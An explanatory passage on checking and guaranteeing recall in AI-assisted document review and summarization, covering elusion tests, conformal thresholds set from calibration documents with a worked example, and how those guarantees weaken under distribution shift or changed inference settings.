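Measured recall can depend as much on who decides what is relevant as on the search method. In one comparison, a generative AI tool reached 87.7% recall and an established process combining machine learning with human review reached 64.4%. Human reviewers could remove documents from the established process's results but not from the AI tool's, and an expert with a different idea of relevance judged both. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) found that the difference in recall almost disappeared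 when both methods were measured in the same way.

An elusion test also needs a set of items to sample from. It would work for sentences left out of a summary, or for files in which a security agent reported no vulnerabilities. A report on a project's risks has no set of rejected risks to sample, but someone could read a random sample of the project's documents instead.

### A recall guarantee from past cases

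An elusion test measures recall after a search. Conformal methods use earlier cases to set a threshold that should keep recall high in future cases. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use this approach for summaries made up of sentences copied from a document. They need a set of calibration documents in which someone has marked the important sentences. For a 90% chance of keeping every important sentence, the method works as follows:

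1. A language model gives each sentence in 100 calibration documents an importance score from 0 to 1.
2. For each document, the method records the lowest score of any sentence marked as important. A higher threshold would lose that sentence.
3. It sorts these 100 numbers and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold.
4. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above the threshold.

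Suppose the threshold is 0.35. The new document also has a lowest-scoring important sentence, although nobody knows which one it is. If the new document comes from the same source as the calibration documents, that sentence's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the 100 recorded numbers. Ten of these positions are below the threshold, so the chance of losing an important sentence is 10/101, or just under 10%. This holds even if the language model's scores are poor.

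Poor scores make the summary longer. When the guarantee was weakened to an 80% chance of keeping at least 80% of the important sentences, the best model removed only 37% of the sentences in transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Only about 10% of the sentences were important, so most of each summary was unnecessary. Simply instructing a language model to keep a given share of the important information produced much shorter summaries, but only 55% to 70% of them kept that share.

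In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) averaged four sets of scores, each based on different examples of what counts as relevant. Averaging removed more irrelevant text in all seven tasks. With 100 calibration documents per task, the share of documents that met the recall target was within one percentage point of the intended level on average.

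Like OmitEHR, this method relies on people's judgement of what is important, so it can share their blind spots. Its guarantee also holds only on average over all documents. If 90% of a hospital's records are routine and 10% are unusual, a method could meet a 90% guarantee and still fail on every unusual record.

The guarantee no longer holds when new documents differ from the calibration documents. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold of 0.35 using surgery records and then applies it to psychiatry records, where the model often gives important sentences scores of about 0.2. The psychiatry summaries would omit those sentences. The calculation above does not apply here because the new document's lowest score is no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions.

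*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds how much a guarantee can weaken when the calibration documents and the new documents come from different sources. The guarantee falls by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. If the distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee could fall to 70%. A developer would have to know the distance to use this bound, and calibration documents alone cannot reveal it because they come from only one of the sources.

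Changing how a model runs can make it miss the right answer more often than intended. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated models to include the right answer 90% of the time under one combination of settings, such as numerical precision and randomness, then used them under another. On one set of questions, they included the right answer an average of 90.2% of the time with matching settings, 63.9% with mismatched ones, and 50.8% with the worst mismatch. More cautious thresholds restored the 90% target in nearly all cases.

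Developers can also recalibrate on documents from the new source, but someone still has to make a small reference list by marking the important sentences in them.
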